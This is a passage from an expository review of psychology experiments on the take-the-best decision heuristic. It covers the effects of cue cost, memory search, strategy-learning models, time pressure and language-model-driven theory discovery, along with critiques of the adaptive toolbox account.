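The 15% in the second row makes take-the-best look more popular than it was. Some of those people guessed on most questions without buying anything, and others searched in no sensible order. Only one of the 16 people in the first experiment behaved consistently with take-the-best throughout, apart from swapping the two cues with nearly equal validities.

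A stricter count includes only people who knew the right cue order, searched in it, and bought needless cues on fewer than 20% of questions. By that count, 4 of the 12 people in the second experiment and 11 of the 24 in the third used take-the-best. Newell and Shanks's figure of 75% for the third experiment is 12 of the 16 people who had learned the order, and one of those 12 guessed on 86% of questions. Two more people stopped searching just as reliably but had misjudged the order. So about half of the participants used take-the-best under conditions designed to favour it.

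Stopping was the better policy at both prices. When the best cue favours company A, one more cue can't change a sensible choice, because every other cue is weaker. Even seeing all three remaining cues would raise a person's chance of being right by only about three percentage points on average, which is worth 0.3p when a right answer pays 10p. Each cue cost 1p. In the first experiment, buying more cues could at least teach people something about them. In the other two, people already knew the order of the cues, and many still paid for extra evidence. Several said after the second experiment that the random element bothered them. A company with four good signs sometimes lost to one with none, so they didn't trust a single cue.

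The third experiment removed that random element. A person using take-the-best would have earned about £3.50 over the 120 questions, compared with £3.00 for guessing every time and £1.20 for buying every cue. Two participants were equally accurate, but the one who always bought all four cues earned £0.75, while the one who never bought an unnecessary cue earned £3.47.

Take-the-best gives the wrong answer on only eight of the 120 pairs in this experiment, those in which weaker cues jointly outweigh a stronger one. Errors on these pairs are a sign that someone is using it. The same people, with the same knowledge, relied on one cue much less often when the others were free. They got an average of 1.5 of the eight pairs right when they had to buy the cues on a computer, and 4.0 when they saw every cue for free on paper. Eleven people missed all eight on the computer, compared with two on paper.

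Arndt Bröder found a similar effect of price in 2000, in the experiments on which Newell and Shanks modelled theirs. Take-the-best fitted the choices of about 65% of his participants when cues were expensive and about 15% when they were cheap or free. He told participants the cues' validities and made them buy the cues in order of validity, which favoured take-the-best, but about a third still did something else when cues were expensive.

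Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review both sets of experiments and raise the concern that high prices may simply put people off buying cues, whether or not the cues are worth the money. The arithmetic above supports this concern, since people in the first experiment bought far more cues when cues were relatively cheap, although the extra ones weren't worth buying at either price.

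Bröder later kept the price of cues constant and varied how much the additional cues improved a person's winnings. Across 11 groups, the share of people whose choices fitted take-the-best rose with its payoff relative to a weighted additive rule, with a correlation of .83. This is much better evidence that people use take-the-best where it suits the environment, because reluctance to pay for cues can't explain the pattern. The correlation is between groups, though, and in every group a substantial minority used the less profitable rule. Bröder and his colleagues tested 15 personality measures, but none explained who used which rule.

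People also depart from the search rule. In an experiment by Newell, Tim Rakow and others, participants who could buy cues in any order came to search them in order of success, which combines validity with discrimination rate, rather than validity alone. Simulated learners do something similar when they reorder their cues after each answer. In another study, by Newell, Nicola Weston and Shanks, 38% of participants kept paying for a cue that had no connection with the right answer.

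### Searching memory

Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed take-the-best for people who answer from memory, but the share-prediction experiments showed the cues on a screen. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer used an imaginary criminal case to test people who had to rely on memory. Participants first learned details about a set of suspects, such as what each was wearing. They then learned from witness reports which details mattered most, and had to say which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty without seeing the details again. Take-the-best was much more common than in the experiments with screens.

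Response times support this. Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier found that people whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer to answer when the first discriminating cue was further down the ranking. Someone who always recalled every cue would have no reason to slow down this way. A few people in one experiment seemed to use a simpler rule, recalling cues in whatever order they came to mind and stopping at the first that discriminated.

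The on-screen experiments suggest that people don't use take-the-best to save mental effort. Bröder and Schiffer asked half of their participants to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits while choosing between shares. Take-the-best earned slightly more than weighing the cues in this task. It fitted the choices of 60% of the people who could concentrate fully and only 26% of those who were also counting. In related experiments where take-the-best also earned more, people whose choices fitted it scored slightly higher on an intelligence test than those who weighed the cues.

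Bröder and Newell conclude that adding up a few visible cues takes little effort, and that the hard part is figuring out which rule works best. A distracted person is less likely to notice that she can safely ignore most of the cues. But retrieving facts from memory does take effort, and in Bröder and Schiffer's criminal case, people used take-the-best more when they were distracted. These experiments had at most three options and six cues. In larger problems, weighing the cues may be hard enough to affect which rule people use.

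Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, read the evidence more favourably, as strong support for the view that many people's inferences from memory follow take-the-best where it suits the environment. They also cite a study of residential burglary in which experts used simple search and stopping rules more often than novices. The brain-imaging evidence they cite is less relevant to whether people choose the rule, because Patrick Khader and colleagues had taught their participants take-the-best beforehand. Participants linked company names to pictures of faces, houses and other things, each of which served as a cue. The brain region that responds to faces became more active only when a face was needed for the decision, which is good evidence that people can limit their search of memory to the cues they need.

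### Learning which rule pays

If choosing a rule is the hard part, people should get better at it with practice. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested this in 2006 by having people choose repeatedly between investments with several attributes and giving them feedback after each choice. When a single attribute determined the better investment, people learned within minutes to rely on a one-reason rule.

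Their model of this learning has a person hold an expectancy, q, for each strategy she knows. She picks a strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total:

p(i) = q(i) / (q(1) + q(2) + … ).

A person's initial expectancy for strategy i is q(i) = r × w × β(i), where r is the payoff for a right answer, β(i) is the share of her initial preference that strategy i receives, and w is how much experience it takes to shift those preferences. The model then adds whatever she earns with a strategy to that strategy's expectancy. It also includes occasional errors in applying the strategy.

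Rieskamp applied the model to another study by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people each answered 180 questions about shares. A right answer paid 7p and each of the six cues cost 1p. The average estimates were w = 18 and β = .41 for take-the-best, leaving .59 for the weighted additive rule. A participant with these values would start with a total expectancy of 7 × 18 = 126, about 52 for take-the-best and 74 for the weighted additive rule, and would have a 41% chance of using take-the-best. If she then used take-the-best on five questions and earned 5p on each after paying for cues, its expectancy would rise to 77 and her chance of using it to 51%.

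The participants did change in this way: the weighted additive rule predicted their early choices better, and take-the-best their later ones. The model estimated that 14 of the 24 had started with a preference for weighing, although someone who compared costs and benefits at the outset would have started frugally. Buying all six cues left at most 1p per question, while guessing earned 3.5p on average.

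In Rieskamp and Otto's own experiments, the model assigned average probabilities of .74, .75 and .79 to the options people chose, with slips on 5 to 7% of choices. In the study by Newell and colleagues, the average was .71, where guessing would give .50. The estimated rate of slips was higher there, at 18%, probably because the model used the true validities while people had to learn them.

*The environment matters* also found an initial preference for weighing cues. Its 240 participants worked alone or in pairs in environments that favoured either take-the-best or the weighted additive rule. They did better from the start in the environments that favoured weighing. Where they had to switch from weighing to take-the-best, pairs learned faster than individuals.

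People find it harder to adopt the better rule after another rule has worked. Bröder and Schiffer had people choose among three companies 160 times, and for half of the people the better rule changed after the 80th choice. By Rieskamp's classification, take-the-best fitted 79% of people in the first half when it paid better, and the weighted additive rule fitted 58% when weighing the cues paid better. Only 27% weighed the cues after a switch to an environment that favoured weighing, while 65% used take-the-best after the opposite switch.

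The learning model explains why habits last. A person who nearly always uses take-the-best rarely tries anything else, so she doesn't discover that weighing would now work better. But with the estimated settings, the model predicts that weighing would have become the more likely choice only about 100 questions after the experiment ended, and participants were already changing faster than that. Rieskamp therefore considered a version in which people gradually forget earlier results.

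### Two seconds to decide

Time pressure should favour a rule that needs few cues, and in an experiment by Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage, people in a hurry did focus more on the most valid cues. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) tested whether take-the-best is quicker to carry out than tallying. They taught 206 people one of the two rules and gave each person 72 questions about which of two countries would have the higher economic output the following year, with and without a two-second limit. The two rules gave different answers to every question, so the researchers could measure how closely people followed the one they had learned.

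Each question showed seven economic statistics in a new order, with a tick where a country was ahead, a red cross where it was behind and an equals sign for a tie. People using take-the-best were slower than those using tallying. Under the time limit, they often failed to follow their rule, while the tallying group followed theirs about as well as before. The researchers had already excluded 26 of the 99 people in the take-the-best group, mostly because they hadn't mastered the rule or had missed too many deadlines, compared with 1 of 107 in the tallying group.

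Take-the-best was slow here because people had to find the most important of the seven statistics, check it, and then find the next one if the countries tied, while ignoring the other ticks and crosses. With tallying, they could see at a glance which country had more ticks. Under the time limit, the take-the-best group's choices matched their rule better than chance only if the researchers assumed that participants checked the most important statistic and guessed when the countries tied on it.

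A second experiment, with 194 people, listed the statistics in order of importance and replaced the coloured symbols with words such as "better" and "worse". This time the take-the-best group was faster and followed its rule more consistently, and the time limit hurt tallying more. The speed of a rule therefore depends on how the cues are presented as well as on how many it needs. The researchers changed the order and the symbols together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

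These people had no choice of rule, so we can't infer from the experiments what they would have done spontaneously. The experiments do help to explain why results differ when people recall cues from memory and when they read them on a screen. A person recalling facts has to retrieve each one separately, so every extra cue takes more effort, but a screen can show her several at once.

### Rules that computers found in human choices

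Several recent studies have used language models to build new theories of how people choose, and compared these theories with take-the-best and its rivals. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate thousands of realistic prediction problems, assuming that its training text reflects the problems people meet in life. They trained a neural network to solve these problems and compared its choices with people's.

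In experiments by Marcel Binz and colleagues, what people knew about the attributes affected the rule they used. People who knew which attributes mattered most, but not their directions, relied on one reason. Those who knew the directions but not the ranking weighted the attributes equally, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination. Networks trained on matching problems showed the same tendencies but followed each rule less strictly. The researchers measured how unequal a network's weights were on a scale where 0 means equal weights and, with two attributes, .5 means all the weight is on one. The network given the ranking scored .34, so it favoured one attribute but still used the other.

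In a direct comparison, the network best explained the choices of an estimated 73% of people when there were two attributes and 63% when there were four. It outperformed a single-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network, and a similar network trained on hand-made problems. But these people did not know the ranking or the directions of the attributes, and Binz and colleagues had already found that people combine attributes in that condition. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about what people do when they know which cue is best.

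Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated the search for theories as well. In their system, AutoCog, language models propose theories as short programs, design experiments to distinguish them, recruit people online, and replace the theory that does worse. Participants saw several experts' ratings of two products, with each expert's accuracy shown beside the rating, and chose the better product.

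One run used yes-or-no ratings and started from take-the-best and the weighted additive rule. After ten experiments with 25 people each, the best theory was a weighted sum in which each cue's weight is its validity raised to a power that differs from person to person. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, which is tallying, and a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted additive rule. For validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, a power of 5 gives weights of about .59, .33, .17 and .08. Each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it, so the rule makes the same choices as take-the-best.

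A second run used graded ratings and started from take-the-best and tallying. It selected a weighted sum with diminishing returns, in which a rise from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The researchers registered this theory's predictions in advance and tested them on new participants. When the theory and take-the-best predicted different choices, participants chose the theory's option about 63% of the time. They preferred a one-point advantage low on the scale to an equal one high on the scale in 58% of cases.

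Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, then ran AutoCog without people, using choices simulated by Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. They checked the resulting theories against the ten human experiments from the run with graded ratings. The table shows how far each theory's predictions typically were from the share of people choosing an option, in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error). The middle column uses an older study by Benjamin Hilbig's group, which AutoCog had not learned from:

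| Rule or theory | Older study, yes-or-no ratings | Ten experiments, graded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 28 | 33 |
| Tallying | 28 | 40 |
| Weighted additive rule | 23 | – |
| Validities raised to a power | 19 | – |
| Ordered search, then a weighted sum | – | 14 |
| Diminishing returns | – | 13 |

The classic rules did clearly worse, but the conditions were unfavourable to take-the-best. Every rating was visible and free, there was no time limit, and nobody had to remember anything. Bröder's experiments suggest that few people would use take-the-best in such a setting. The diminishing-returns theory also had an advantage in the last column, because AutoCog had developed it from those ten experiments.

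The comparison also pooled everyone's choices. If half of a group used take-the-best and half used tallying, neither rule would predict the group's average well, but a theory with a different power for each person could, even though nobody was using an intermediate rule. Earlier experiments had already made it implausible that everyone uses take-the-best in this task. These results rule that out, but they don't rule out that some people use it.

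The best theory from the simulated choices keeps part of take-the-best. A person checks cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that discriminates strongly enough. She adds up the weighted differences only if no cue does.

### Can a toolbox be wrong?

When someone stops at the first cue that discriminates between the options, adaptive toolbox researchers can say she used take-the-best, and when she keeps looking, they can say she used tallying or a weighted sum. Critics object that a theory explains nothing if it can account for every result this way. Newell and Shanks add that, on the toolbox view, the environment is supposed to determine which heuristic a person uses, but in their experiments people in identical conditions behaved very differently, and in no condition did nearly everyone use take-the-best.

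The objection is more pressing because the strategies people appear to use depend partly on which ones researchers include in the comparison. Bröder and Schiffer compared take-the-best with several compensatory strategies and concluded that people who had learned to weigh cues didn't switch when take-the-best began to pay better. Rieskamp reanalysed the same choices with only one compensatory strategy and found that 65% of those people were using take-the-best after the change.

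Each tool makes definite predictions. Someone using take-the-best would get all eight of Newell and Shanks's critical pairs wrong, but most participants got at least one right. The claim about when people use take-the-best is the one that needs testing. Bröder's experiments with different payoffs tested it, because the researchers could calculate which rule would earn more without looking at people's choices. The learning model also makes the toolbox testable, and it wrongly predicted that people would change their habits more slowly than they did. Adding forgetting makes the model fit those data, so the revised model needs testing on new data.

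Lieder and Griffiths (2017) developed a theory of how people learn when to use each heuristic, and confirmed its distinctive predictions in four experiments. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* used a computer to work out which heuristics are best for each environment before comparing them with people's choices. People adapted to the environment broadly as predicted. The study tested gambles rather than inferences, but its method prevents researchers from choosing a heuristic to fit the result.

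Newell's alternative to a box of tools is an adjustable spanner, a single procedure in which people collect evidence until it reaches a threshold. If a cue's evidence is log(v / (1 − v)), where v is its validity, the four cues in the share experiments provide about 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.80. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 stops at the first cue that discriminates, as take-the-best does. Someone with a threshold of 5 always looks at all four cues.

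Bröder and Newell accept that changes of threshold are hard to distinguish from changes of strategy. The spanner account also faces the same objection as the toolbox account, because a researcher who can choose any threshold after seeing the data can explain almost any amount of searching. Both accounts need a theory of how people choose the threshold or the strategy.

They can still make different predictions about where a person will stop. Someone with a threshold of 1 stops if the .80 cue discriminates, but if the first two cues tie and the .70 cue discriminates, she goes on to the .69 cue. Someone who keeps a running score with validities as weights continues after the .80 cue, because the other three cues could outweigh it, but stops after the .70 cue, because the .69 cue can't. Someone using take-the-best would stop in both cases.
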